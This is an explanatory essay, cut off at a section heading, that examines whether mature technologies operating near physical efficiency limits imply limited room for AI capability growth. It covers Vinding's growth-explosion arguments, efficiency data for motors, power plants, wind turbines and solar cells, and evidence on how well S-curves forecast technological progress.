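# Do mature technologies near their design limits imply limited room for AI capability growth?

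## What is the argument, and who makes it?

In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy put the efficiency of motors, pumps, hydroelectric plants and power lines at "often around 90%". A motor that is 90% efficient can never become twice as efficient, because it would then have to give out more energy than it takes in. Its efficiency can improve by a factor of 1.11 at most (100% divided by 90%).

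Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved very fast, and some forecasters expect it to keep improving until it transforms science and the economy. Several writers reply that other technologies also improved fast, and that many of them now work close to the best that physics allows. They expect AI, or the economic growth that people hope to get from it, to level off in the same way.

A technology's physical limit is the best performance that the laws of physics or mathematics allow for its function, whatever the design. Its headroom factor is that limit divided by present performance, so the motor's headroom factor is 1.11. With these two terms the argument runs as follows:

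1. Every function that a machine performs has a physical limit.
2. Many of the technologies on which the economy depends have small headroom factors.
3. Progress slows well before a technology reaches its limit; it does not run at full speed and then stop.
4. AI is in the same position. Either machine intelligence has a ceiling of its own not far above present systems, or AI can act and grow only through chips, power stations and factories that are close to theirs.
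5. Therefore AI has limited room to improve, or limited power to speed up economic growth.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, whose two halves need different kinds of support. The claim that intelligence has a nearby ceiling rests on analogy, since the efficiency of a motor doesn't show how well a program could prove theorems or plan an experiment. The claim that AI depends on other machines needs no analogy, because AI plainly runs on chips and electricity. But this dependence shows, at most, that AI will spread or act more slowly than it otherwise would, which is compatible with very capable AI.

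### Magnus Vinding's case against a growth explosion

The fullest source for the argument is the work of the writer Magnus Vinding. His *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021) gives five reasons to doubt that the world economy will some day grow orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than it does now. Most economists who make long-range projections foresee slower growth. Innovation and scientific progress have slowed. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is coming to an end. Supercomputers have fallen behind their earlier trend. And many technologies cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient, since motors and pumps are already about 90% efficient and the best solar panels above 40%.

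Only the last of these reasons is about mature machines, and the claim Vinding bases on it is modest. A solar panel that is 40% efficient could still, in theory, somewhat more than double its output, but physics rules out a tenfold or hundredfold gain in efficiency.

Vinding also answered three objections. The first was that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew exponentially between 2012 and 2018. Vinding replied that this growth seemed to have ended in 2018 and was too expensive to sustain, and pointed to the AI company DeepMind, whose losses rose from $154 million in 2016 to $572 million in 2018. The second was based on a statistical model by David Roodman that projects much faster economic growth. Vinding noted that nearly all the actual growth rates from 1980 to 2019 fall in the low part of the model's predicted range, and that the fit gets worse with time. The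 third was that explosive growth would matter so much that it deserves extra weight. Vinding answered that the importance of an outcome does not make it more likely.

The reply about training runs has held up worst. By 2023, Vinding was describing the computing power behind large language models as growing rapidly, and questioned instead whether developers could keep paying for it.

In a longer 2022 essay, Vinding used the same evidence in a wider argument that distinguishes two senses of "intelligence": the everyday sense of individual mental ability, and a broader sense of the power to achieve a wide range of goals with all available tools. A Moon landing, for example, required able engineers, but also fuel, alloys, test stands and computers, which no individual's cleverness could have replaced. Vinding adds that human brains have not grown noticeably in the last 20,000 years, while humanity's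 power to achieve its goals has grown enormously.

People who see the two senses as nearly the same thing tend to expect an explosion. They think limited mental ability is the main thing holding growth back, so machines that surpass people at enough mental tasks would remove the obstacle, and the economy might then double in months or weeks. Vinding thinks mental ability is more likely to be one bottleneck among many. A bottleneck is an input that holds back the whole process when the other inputs improve and it does not. In an excerpt from the book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding imagines a sudden millionfold increase in the number of agents writing software, and expects hardware and energy shortages to stop the advance soon afterwards.

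Vinding's 2022 essay cites Murphy's remark about motors and power lines here. Vinding reasons that once a machine is nearly perfect, the only way to get more output is to build more machines, whereas earlier generations could also build better ones. Murphy was writing about energy and economic growth and drew no conclusion about AI. He estimated that society's overall energy efficiency was rising by about 1% a year and could at best double, so at that rate the gains would run out this century.

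Vinding's other main source is the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that many of the great improvements in American life could happen only once. In *Is US economic growth over?*, Gordon (2012) notes that the average housewife in North Carolina in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tonnes of water, and that running water ended this labour for good. The same goes for heating and cooling the home and for the move from farms to cities. Gordon sees innovation as a series of separate inventions, each followed by decades of smaller improvements that use up its potential. He argues that this took about a century for the inventions of 1870 to 1900, which include electric light, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. Vinding adds the speed of communication to Gordon's list, because once signals travel around the Earth at the speed of light, no later network can make them go faster.

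Gordon's examples support a different argument from Murphy's. A tap that delivers clean water has satisfied a need, and that benefit comes only once, but the tap hasn't reached a thermodynamic limit. Whether AI will run out of unsatisfied needs in the same way depends on what people want done, not on how efficient machines are.

Vinding's 2022 essay presents each consideration as weak evidence on its own and claims only that they become persuasive together. When a reader objected that Murphy's list was cherry-picked, Vinding answered that it was a set of examples, not a representative sample. In the same discussion, Vinding agreed that many technologies are still far from their ultimate limits, and asked readers to distinguish how much improvement remains possible from how fast it can be achieved. Slow percentage growth can also produce large absolute gains. Vinding calculates that if the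 world economy grew at 3% a year for two centuries, it would then add more than eleven times today's world output in a single year.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who accepts the premises might conclude that AI systems will soon stop improving or, more mildly, that they will keep improving but more slowly as they approach some limit. Someone could also hold that AI systems will improve a great deal but still change the world less than people expect, because everything else that production requires will lag behind.

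These conclusions need separate evidence. To show that improvement will stop soon, someone would have to find a limit on AI ability and show that current systems are close to it, and evidence about motors can't show either. To show that improvement will slow, evidence that some input to AI, such as chips, electricity or training data, is becoming scarce or expensive would be enough. Mature machines most directly support the claim that AI's effects will be modest, since an AI system used to build a bridge or test a drug has to work through machines and procedures it did not design.

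Vinding argues mainly for modest effects, specifically that economic growth will not explode. In an appendix added to the 2022 essay in March 2023, Vinding also predicts that within a few years large AI models will improve at a slower relative rate, because of the cost of computing, the slow growth of memory speed and a shortage of good training text. None of these is a limit on intelligence, and Vinding does not say that AI ability must stop growing.

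### Physical, design and practical limits

"Limit" can mean several things. Heat engines, which turn heat into motion, have a strict physical limit. If the hot side of the engine has absolute temperature T<sub>h</sub> and the surroundings T<sub>c</sub>, no engine can convert more than the fraction (T<sub>h</sub> − T<sub>c</sub>) / T<sub>h</sub> of the heat into work. Do the Math calculates that this maximum is 80% for a power plant running at 1,500 kelvin in surroundings at room temperature, about 300 kelvin.

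A design limit is the best that one design, or one family of designs, can reach. The incandescent bulb, which makes light by heating a wire, gave about 14 lumens per watt of electricity, and decades of work on better wires could not have improved it much. By 2011, light-emitting diodes, which don't use a hot wire, gave 60 to 80 lumens per watt. The physical limit for white light is about 250. Someone who had studied only incandescent bulbs would have been wrong to conclude from their design limit that lighting in general had little room to improve.

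Other limits are practical and come from cost or lack of demand. Passenger aircraft have not become faster since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and Gordon observes that they now fly somewhat slower to save fuel. Physics permits faster flight, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, but too few people would pay for it.

The distinction matters for AI because a slowdown in progress would look much the same from outside whether it came from a physical limit, a design limit or the cost of training, but only a physical limit would be permanent. Developers might reach a design limit by exhausting what today's language models can do, while machine intelligence in general remained far from any physical limit. They might also stop short of both limits because the next model costs too much to train.

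### Others who reason from limits

Unlike Vinding, who reasons from machines to growth, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis starts with the shape of growth itself. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that everything in nature that seems to grow exponentially is really following an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens toward a ceiling. He is arguing against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a "Singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence will overtake and merge with human intelligence. Modis estimates that the trends Kurzweil relies on have about one order of magnitude of growth left, and that the pace of change will soon begin to fall.

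Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that the overall trend continues because new technologies keep replacing old ones. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find that his dispute with Modis comes down to which curve each man fits to history; Kurzweil thinks they differ only over how long the levelling off will take. Modis does not rule out large advances in AI. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he expects the next great milestone around 2033 and thinks it may be a cluster of achievements that includes AI.

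Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy and technology, argues from measured rates of improvement that the material world changes slowly. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, he compares the 46% annual improvement of Moore's law with the 1.5 to 3% that is normal in farming, power generation, transport and steel. Growth of 2% a year is slow, but it does not by itself show that a limit is near. American corn yields have risen at about that rate since 1950, and by 2014 they had more than tripled. In *Innovation with grains of salt*, Smil calls computing the most important exception to the general pattern, but he still doubts that language models will fundamentally change society, crime or politics.

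More recently, Smil has turned to the electricity that AI consumes. In a webinar summarised in Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil*, he cites forecasts that US data centres will need about 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2030, roughly the steady consumption of fifty cities of a million people. He doubts that anyone can build power plants and grids that quickly. This is a practical limit in the sense above, and money and time could ease it.

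The philosopher David Thorstad holds a view similar to that of these writers, but for different reasons. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that the idea of AI systems improving themselves until they far exceed human intelligence depends on implausible assumptions about growth.

### What the argument has to answer

Most people on both sides accept that no exponential lasts for ever. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) treats that much as settled by history and leaves open how far AI's curve can go. A reply to the doubters, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that every such curve bends in the end, and objects that it need not bend at the moment when somebody happens to be analysing it. So the dispute turns on distance and timing, and on whether the comparison with machines is a fair one. In plain words, those who make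 the argument have to answer these questions:

- How close are mature technologies to their limits, and are motors typical of them?
- Do technologies flatten along one regular curve, and can anyone tell in advance where the ceiling lies?
- Is there a point beyond which better thinking no longer helps, and are human beings already near it?
- How much better can chips and software still become, and does each increase in computing power buy a smaller gain in ability than the one before?
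- Has AI progress in fact begun to slow?
- If AI systems became far more able than people, how much would slow machines, scarce energy and long experiments hold them back?

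## How close are mature technologies to their limits?

Large electric motors are closer to their limit of 100% efficiency than Murphy's figure of about 90% suggests. According to the engineering company ABB, large synchronous motors, whose rotors turn exactly in step with the supply current, typically reach 98.2 to 98.5%. ABB set a record of 99.05% in 2017 and beat it eight years later with a 56-megawatt motor, built for an Indian steel plant, that reached 99.13% in tests. That motor has a headroom factor of 1.009, so no successor can get even 1% more mechanical energy from the same electricity.

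Porsby (2026) explains in *What are the limits to motor efficiency?* that setting the new record required cutting energy losses by about 8%. Another cut of that size would be much harder and would raise efficiency only to about 99.2%. Porsby, who leads research on such motors at ABB, still expects the practical limit to rise gradually as design software improves and manufacturing becomes more precise. These small gains can be worth paying for. ABB's standard design would have been 98.64% efficient, and the company estimates that the better motor will save $5.9 million in electricity over 25 years and recover its extra cost in just over three months.

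Power lines also have an efficiency limit of 100%. They lose energy because the current heats the wire, and the loss rises with the square of the current. Engineers therefore transmit power at high voltage, because doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power and cuts this loss to a quarter. The American grid is about 95% efficient, compared with the 90% that Do the Math assumes.

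Power stations that burn fuel are heat engines, so their efficiency cannot exceed the Carnot limit, which depends on temperature and is 80% for a plant running at 1,500 kelvin. The most efficient are combined-cycle plants, in which the hot exhaust of a gas turbine boils water for a steam turbine. The turbine maker GE reported records of 62.22% in 2016 and 63.08% in 2018. Siemens Energy then reached 64.18% at Keadby in England in May 2024, a record also listed in Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*. This gain of about two percentage points in eight years is slow, though faster than the 1% in ten years that GE considers normal.

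A hotter turbine would raise the Carnot limit, to 85% at 2,000 kelvin, if engineers could find blades that survive the heat. Cullen (2009), in *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, judged that plants that burn fuel were unlikely to get much above 65% efficiency, because better materials and similar refinements would bring only small gains. Fifteen years later, the Keadby plant reached just under 65%. A fuel cell avoids the Carnot limit because it turns a fuel's chemical energy into electricity without burning the fuel.

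A wind turbine collects energy by slowing the air, but it can't collect all the wind's energy, because air that stopped completely would block the wind behind it. The German physicist Albert Betz calculated the maximum about a century ago. Let r be the speed of the air far behind the rotor divided by its speed far in front. The air crosses the rotor at the average of the two speeds and loses the difference in kinetic energy, so the rotor captures a share ½(1 + r)(1 − r²) of the wind's power. This share is greatest when r is one third, where it equals 16/27, or 59.3%. Good modern turbines capture 45 to 50% at their best wind speed.

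A solar cell made from a single material (a single-junction cell) can't convert all the energy in sunlight, because light comes in packets called photons that carry different amounts of energy. Photons with too little energy can't free an electron in the material, and any energy beyond what the electron needs becomes heat. Resilience's *Don't be a PV efficiency snob* roughly estimates that silicon loses 23% of the energy in sunlight the first way and 33% the second, leaving 44%. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated a stricter limit that also accounts for the light any working cell must emit. Their limit is about 33% for silicon and only slightly higher for the ideal material. The best silicon cells in laboratories convert about 28%.

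Vinding's figure of more than 40% for the best solar panels exceeds the Shockley–Queisser limit because these cells stack several materials, each suited to a different part of the spectrum. In theory, a cell with an unlimited number of layers could convert about 87% of the energy in concentrated sunlight. The Shockley–Queisser limit is therefore a design limit, like that of the incandescent bulb.

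| Technology | Source of the limit | Limit | Performance | Headroom factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large electric motor | Conservation of energy | 100% | 99.13% (record) | 1.009 |
| Power transmission | Conservation of energy | 100% | about 90% | 1.11 |
| Gas-fired power station | Carnot limit at 1,500 kelvin | 80% | 64.18% (record) | 1.25 |
| Wind turbine | Betz limit | 59.3% | 45–50% | 1.2–1.3 |
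| Silicon solar cell | Shockley–Queisser limit | about 33% | about 28% (laboratory) | 1.2 |

### Heat pumps, crops and rock crushing

The reader who accused Vinding of cherry-picking listed technologies that remain far from their limits, drawing on a book that the researcher Anders Sandberg is writing about what physics permits. The list included heat pumps, farming, rock crushing and computers, which use far more energy per operation than physics requires.

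A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from a colder place to a warmer one, as a refrigerator does, so it can deliver more energy as heat than it consumes. Thermodynamics caps the ratio of heat delivered to electricity consumed at T<sub>h</sub> / (T<sub>h</sub> − T<sub>c</sub>), where T<sub>h</sub> and T<sub>c</sub> are the absolute temperatures of the warm and cold sides. For a room at 20°C (293 kelvin) and outdoor air at 10°C (283 kelvin), the cap is 293/10, or about 29. Actual heat pumps reach about 4, so the headroom factor is about 7.

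Do the Math nevertheless puts heat pumps and refrigerators within a factor of two or three of their limits. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different temperatures. The example refrigerator in Do the Math has an ideal ratio of 11, which implies a difference of about 25°C between the cold compartment and the kitchen. Actual refrigerators reach about a third of that ratio.

A heat pump falls so far short of 29 partly because the fluid inside it has to be warmer than the room and colder than the outdoor air, or heat would not flow in the right direction. If the fluid is at 40°C on the warm side and 0°C on the cold side, the ideal ratio is 313/40, or about 8, and a pump that achieves 4 reaches half of that. Larger heat exchangers would allow smaller temperature differences between the fluid and the air and bring the ratio closer to 29, but they would make the pump bulkier and more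 expensive.

Crops have much more room for improvement. The reader estimated that a typical field turns about 0.1% of the sunlight falling on it into food, and that about a tenth as much ends up in meat and other animal products. Biologists calculate that photosynthesis, as plants now carry it out, could store at most about 4.6% of sunlight in crops like wheat and 6% in crops like maize. *The role of end-use energy conversion efficiency as a climate mitigation tool* (Paoli, 2019) gives a figure of about 4% for plants' conversion of sunlight into wood and crops. The reader's figure is so much lower partly because it counts only food, not stems and roots, and because many fields lie bare for part of the year. Breeders and farmers could therefore increase yields many times over before reaching the limit of photosynthesis, which is only one design for capturing sunlight.

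Rock crushing is about 1% efficient by the reader's estimate, which suggests room for roughly a 100-fold improvement. Such figures usually count only the energy needed to create the new surfaces of the broken rock as useful. Nearly all the rest becomes heat. No mill in use comes near the ideal, and the size of the gap doesn't show that engineers know how to close it.

Vinding answers that Murphy's list was only a set of examples, and so concedes that the list cannot show how much room technology has left to improve on average. But Vinding's argument about bottlenecks does not depend on an average. If some essential machines can no longer improve and nothing can replace them, they may hold back the rest of the economy even while heat pumps and farms get better.

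The reader's list has a similar weakness, because a large headroom factor means little if the technology uses only a small part of the world's energy. Do the Math gives the example of furnaces and water heaters, which consume about 10% of the energy used in the United States. If ideal heat pumps replaced them all and used a tenth of the energy, the country would save only 9% of its total. A fair test has to include every kind of device and weight each one by the energy that passes through it.

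### Counting every device

The engineer Jonathan Cullen used 2005 energy data to make such a count for the whole world, in the same thesis that assessed power stations. Ordinary efficiency, which is useful energy out divided by energy in, was a poor basis for the count because it treats all energy as equally valuable. A good gas furnace turns 95% of its fuel's energy into heat, so it looks almost perfect by this measure, yet a heat pump can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity.

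Cullen therefore measured exergy, the most work that a given amount of energy could do. Electricity is almost pure exergy, while lukewarm water contains very little. Cullen calculated each device's exergy efficiency, which cannot exceed 100%, by multiplying its ordinary efficiency by a quality factor that reflects how much work its output could do. Gas burners worldwide, for example, turn 64% of their fuel's energy into useful heat, but the quality factor is 21%, so their exergy efficiency is only 13%.

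Multiplying the efficiencies of the steps from raw fuel to final use gives the overall efficiency of each chain. For lighting, the efficiencies were 93% for refining and delivering the fuel, 34% for generating and delivering electricity, and 12% for the lamps, so only about 4% of the original exergy became light.

Cullen and Allwood (2010), in *Theoretical efficiency limits for energy conversion devices*, conclude that world energy demand could fall by almost 90% if every device worked at its theoretical maximum, a headroom factor of about nine. Across 14 types of device, the overall efficiency was 11%. Of the 475 exajoules of energy that entered the system in a year (an exajoule is 10<sup>18</sup> joules), 420 were wasted. Heat flowing from hot things to cooler ones caused 172 exajoules of this loss, combustion caused 128, and friction, which engineers have worked to reduce for centuries,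 caused only 22.

That ninefold headroom is a theoretical maximum, and Cullen warns that much of it may be out of reach in practice. Paoli and Cullen (2019), in *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*, estimated how much of it engineers could use. They allowed for unavoidable friction and the properties of real materials, ignored cost, and required that a device not become bulkier for its power. They built physical models of some devices and, for others, including motors, estimated how far each kind of loss could fall. Better magnetic materials, for instance, could cut the losses in a motor's iron core by 60 to 75%.

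They applied the results to the United Kingdom in 2013. If every device had worked at its technical limit, the country's average efficiency in turning delivered energy into useful energy would have risen from 69% to 88%, a headroom factor of about 1.3. Energy use would have fallen by 25%. The best products already on sale would have cut it by about 16%, so nearly two thirds of the possible saving required no further invention.

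Some devices are much closer to their technical limits than others. The best industrial motors on the market were 96.8% efficient, against a limit of about 98%. Petrol engines in cars averaged 15 to 23%, against a limit of 56 to 62%. The best LED lamps gave 107 lumens per watt, and Paoli and Cullen thought 284 to 350 possible. Motors are therefore among the machines closest to their limits, which makes them a poor guide to how much engines or lamps could improve.

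The two studies give very different estimates of possible savings, 89% in one and 25% in the other. Paoli and Cullen attribute the gap to losses that are unavoidable in practice, but the studies also count different things. The British study leaves out power stations and refineries. It also uses ordinary efficiency, by which a home boiler is nearly perfect, although the boiler's exergy efficiency is only about 15%. And it assumes that each job keeps its present kind of machine, so it does not count the energy a household would save by replacing its boiler with a heat pump. The 25% figure is therefore a better guide to how far existing designs can improve than to how far society could reduce its energy use.

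Switching to a different kind of machine sometimes improves efficiency less than it first seems to. Do the Math estimates that an electric car turns about 70% of the energy it takes from the socket into motion, compared with 20% for a petrol car. But if the electricity comes from a fossil-fuel plant that is 40% efficient, only about 25% of the energy in the plant's fuel becomes motion.

Estimates of technical limits can also be wrong. For motors of 5 to 20 kilowatts, Paoli and Cullen list a technical limit of at most 95.4% efficiency, but also a product already on sale at 96.5%. Their limit for LED lamps is above the 250 lumens per watt that Murphy gave as the physical limit for white light. Murphy assumed light with the same mix of colours as daylight, but a lamp can produce more lumens per watt by concentrating its output in the colours the eye is most sensitive to.

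### How the choice of measure decides the answer

How close an electric motor is to its limit depends on what the measurement includes. A large motor on its own is more than 98% efficient. Cullen's figure for the exergy efficiency of the world's electric motors is lower, at 56%, partly because it includes small and old motors and partly because it counts the pump or compressor that the motor drives. Including the power station as well lowers the figure to 17%. The headroom factors for these three measurements are therefore below 1.02, about 1.8 and about 6.

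Efficiency may have no limit when it is measured by the task people want done, rather than by the performance of a motor or pump. A perfectly insulated house would need no heating, so there is no maximum to the warmth that a unit of heat can provide. Cullen calls houses, vehicles and similar things "passive systems", because they use energy without converting it into a more useful form. Cullen estimates that practical changes to these systems, such as better insulation and lighter vehicles, could save 73% of the energy they use, even if no engine or boiler improved.

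All these efficiencies are shares of some total, so they can't exceed 100%. The same is true of the proportion of test questions that an AI system answers correctly. A system that scores 98% has almost no room to improve on that test, but it may have a great deal on harder ones. Cost, speed, size, precision and the number of machines built are not shares, and their limits, such as the speed of light or the price of raw materials, may be very far away.

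The price of solar panels has improved far more than their efficiency. Measured in 2019 dollars, the price fell from about $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s to about 40 cents in 2019, a factor of about 250, while the efficiency of ordinary panels roughly doubled. An analyst who looked only at efficiency would have seen little room for improvement and missed the fall in price. The price also has a floor, since panels require glass, metal and labour, and cheaper panels do not make the land or the grid connection cheaper. But the price floor cannot be inferred from the Shockley–Queisser limit.

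Wind turbines improved mainly by getting bigger. The Betz limit left little room for efficiency to rise, but the power a turbine can collect rises with the square of its blade length and the cube of the wind speed, and taller towers reach faster wind. A typical commercial turbine of the early 1980s produced about 50 kilowatts, and the largest now produce more than 15 megawatts, 300 times as much.

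Precision can improve even further. When the first accurate caesium atomic clock was built in 1955, clocks were already the most precise instruments of the day, and it kept time to about one part in ten billion. The best clocks today are accurate to about one part in a billion billion, which is about 100 million times better.

Even electric motors are still changing quickly in ways that efficiency does not measure. Paoli and Cullen point out that efficiency usually trades off against power density, the power a machine delivers for its size or weight. Larger windings can make a motor more efficient, for example, but designers of vehicle engines seem to have favoured power density in the past. Much of the present effort goes into making smaller, lighter motors for electric cars. *Ultra-fast 30,000-rpm motor can make your future EV lighter and cheaper* (Heptinstall, 2026) describes a drive from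 the German supplier ZF that spins at up to 30,000 revolutions a minute. ZF aims to make the drive axle smaller and lighter and to use less rare-earth metal in the magnets. *China's new-generation axial flux motor injects dynamics into electric drive industry* (Xiong, 2026) reports that a lighter, more compact Chinese motor has entered mass production.

These gains don't contradict Vinding's claim about efficiency, but they weaken the inference from it to slow growth. Even if the only way to get more from nearly perfect machines is to build more of them, they can become much cheaper to build, as solar panels did.

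## Do technologies flatten along a single S-curve, and can the ceiling be foreseen?

A motor's headroom factor shows how much it can still improve, but not when its progress will slow. The third premise of the argument is about timing: it claims that progress slows well before a technology reaches its limit. People who make this claim usually have an S-curve in mind, and the standard formula for one is the logistic equation:

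dP/dt = rP(1 − P/L)

P is performance at time t, dP/dt is how fast performance is rising, and L is the ceiling. The constant r is the growth rate the technology would have without a ceiling; if r is 0.69 per year, for example, performance at first doubles about once a year. While P is a small fraction of L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Performance rises fastest at the inflection point, when P is half of L. As P approaches L, the term in brackets approaches zero and growth slows to almost nothing.

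*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual reasons for expecting performance to follow an S-curve. A new technology improves slowly while engineers solve its first problems, then quickly as it attracts researchers and money. It slows again either because it reaches a limit of size or scale, or because firms start investing in a rival. In the second case, the technology may still be far from its ceiling.

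S-curves work best for adoption, the share of people who use a product, because the ceiling is known to be 100%. Efficiency also has a known maximum, but cost, speed and computing power do not, so a forecaster fitting an S-curve to them has to infer the ceiling, L, from the data.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose that two technologies both start with a performance of 1 and at first double every year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. The logistic equation gives these paths:

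| Year | Performance with a ceiling of 1,000 | Performance with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 15 | 970 | 7,662 |

After six years the two technologies differ by only about 5%, which is less than the error in many measurements of technology. The first, which has the lower ceiling, reaches its inflection point in year 10, and by year 15 the gap is almost eightfold. In year 6, the first is still growing at 94% of its unconstrained rate, r, and the second at 99%. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that the forecaster has to tell apart two exponentials with nearly the same rate. In practice this is even harder, because the forecaster doesn't know r either, and a slightly lower r with a higher ceiling can fit the early years just as well.

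In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier used artificial data to test whether an S-curve's ceiling can be foreseen. She generated points from an S-curve, added random errors and fitted a new curve each time another point arrived. The fitted curve matched the original only once the data began to level off.

Three error-free data points would be enough to identify a logistic curve. But a real technology need not follow the logistic equation, and then even perfect data may not reveal the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of growth that starts to slow only when performance reaches half the ceiling. Before that point growth is purely exponential whatever the ceiling is, so no amount of early data can reveal it. Similarly, if a new product's first buyers are enthusiasts who behave differently from everyone else, their purchases can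 provide no information about how many other people will eventually buy it.

Fitted S-curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits usually place the inflection point close to the present, and so put the ceiling at about twice the current level. For example, a study published in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times that many cases. They recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a minimum, unless there is reason to think that whatever slows growth acts strongly from the start.

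The error is even larger for Moore's law. *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) fitted a logistic curve to the data from which Gordon Moore first derived the law. The fitted ceiling was below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 the actual figure was about a billion, at least 100,000 times higher.

Modis, who argues from S-curves against Kurzweil, advises forecasters to fit the curve several times, weighting the years differently each time, and to keep the fit with the highest ceiling. That fit usually gives the most weight to recent years, which contain the most information about the slowdown. This method corrects for the tendency to guess the ceiling too low, but it can't recover information that the data don't contain.

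### What the records of real technologies show

In 2005 the marketing scholars Sood and Tellis tested the S-curve on 14 technologies from four markets. They found that performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in front. An observer could easily have mistaken the earlier stagnation for a performance ceiling.

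With two statisticians, the same researchers then built a forecasting model called "step and wait" from this pattern. It predicts the size of a technology's next improvement and the time until it arrives, based on the technology's history and the typical behaviour of others. In the 2012 study, Sood and colleagues compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies from six markets. The data covered 804 technology-years, where a technology-year is one technology observed for one year. For every technology, they recorded the best product on sale, judged by one measure, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They withheld the last five years of data and used each model to predict them.

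The step-and-wait model had a median error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.27 for the logistic curve and 0.45 for exponential growth, the form of Moore's law. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.24, lower than both the logistic and exponential models. When the researchers added information about each technology and its market, such as the year of introduction and the number of competitors, the error of the step-and-wait model fell to 0.13. The errors of the exponential and logistic models were then 0.30 and 0.31.

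This is good evidence against using a smooth S-curve to predict the next few years, but weaker evidence about ceilings. Many of the technologies went about four or five years between improvements, so a forecast of "no change" was bound to do fairly well over a five-year test. Measuring the best product on sale also produces some of the flat stretches, because that measure cannot improve between launches. And the study found no general slowdown in progress; newer technologies improved faster than older ones.

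Researchers who combine many designs and follow them for longer find smoother progress. Magee reports exponential progress in more than 40 long-term cases, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found that an exponential fitted the data well in all 28 fields of technology they examined. Some information technologies have improved faster than exponentially. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* finds that the doubling times of all six trends it examines shortened over time.

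Researchers disagree partly because they track different things. A single lamp design may improve in jumps and then stop, while lighting as a whole keeps improving because new designs replace old ones. Magee and colleagues therefore conclude that Moore's law better describes long-term change when the data come from various designs.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Moore's law, in the general form that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was close behind.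 The two gave similar forecasts because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially.

They would give different forecasts for a product that has saturated its market. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production. If production doubles every two years, cost falls by almost 11% a year. If the market is full and the next doubling takes 20 years, cost falls by only about 1% a year. Progress would look flat on a chart against time, although the technology might be far from any physical limit. If Wright's law is right, some mature technologies may have slowed simply because their markets are full.

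Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled cost as a random walk around an exponential trend. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look. They tested the model on 53 technologies with more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years, and it predicted the size of the forecast errors well. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. For solar modules, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

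None of these laws includes a ceiling, so the two hindcasting studies show that extending an exponential trend often works for a decade or two. They did not compare this method with fitting an S-curve, and most of their records are too short to show how technologies behave over a century.

### Selection by outcome

Electric motors, power lines and airliners come to mind as examples of mature technology because their progress has already slowed. A list made this way can't show when a young technology will slow, because it includes only technologies that already have. A fair estimate would require choosing technologies by a rule that ignores what happened to them later. For example, researchers could take every product that was improving by more than 5% a year in 1950 and count how many had slowed by 1960.

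Technologies that people call mature have also improved again. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites earlier research on old technologies that advanced rapidly once a rival threatened them. Home iceboxes improved dramatically when electric refrigerators appeared, and better gas lighting nearly bankrupted Edison's young electricity company. Few people remember these advances because the rivals eventually replaced the older technologies.

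The studies that find steady exponential progress have the opposite bias. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, corn, nuclear electricity and power from combined-cycle gas plants. This suited their aim of studying improving technologies, but they judged improvement over the whole record, including years that a forecaster would not yet have seen. Technologies that stalled early were more likely to be dropped, so the remaining 53 probably make trends look more durable than they are.

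Data availability adds to this bias, because Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, and statisticians are more likely to keep such figures for products that continue to sell. So technologies flatten less regularly than the list of mature machines suggests, but probably more regularly than the databases suggest. Neither source gives a reliable probability that a particular young technology will slow down within the next few years.

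### The airspeed record

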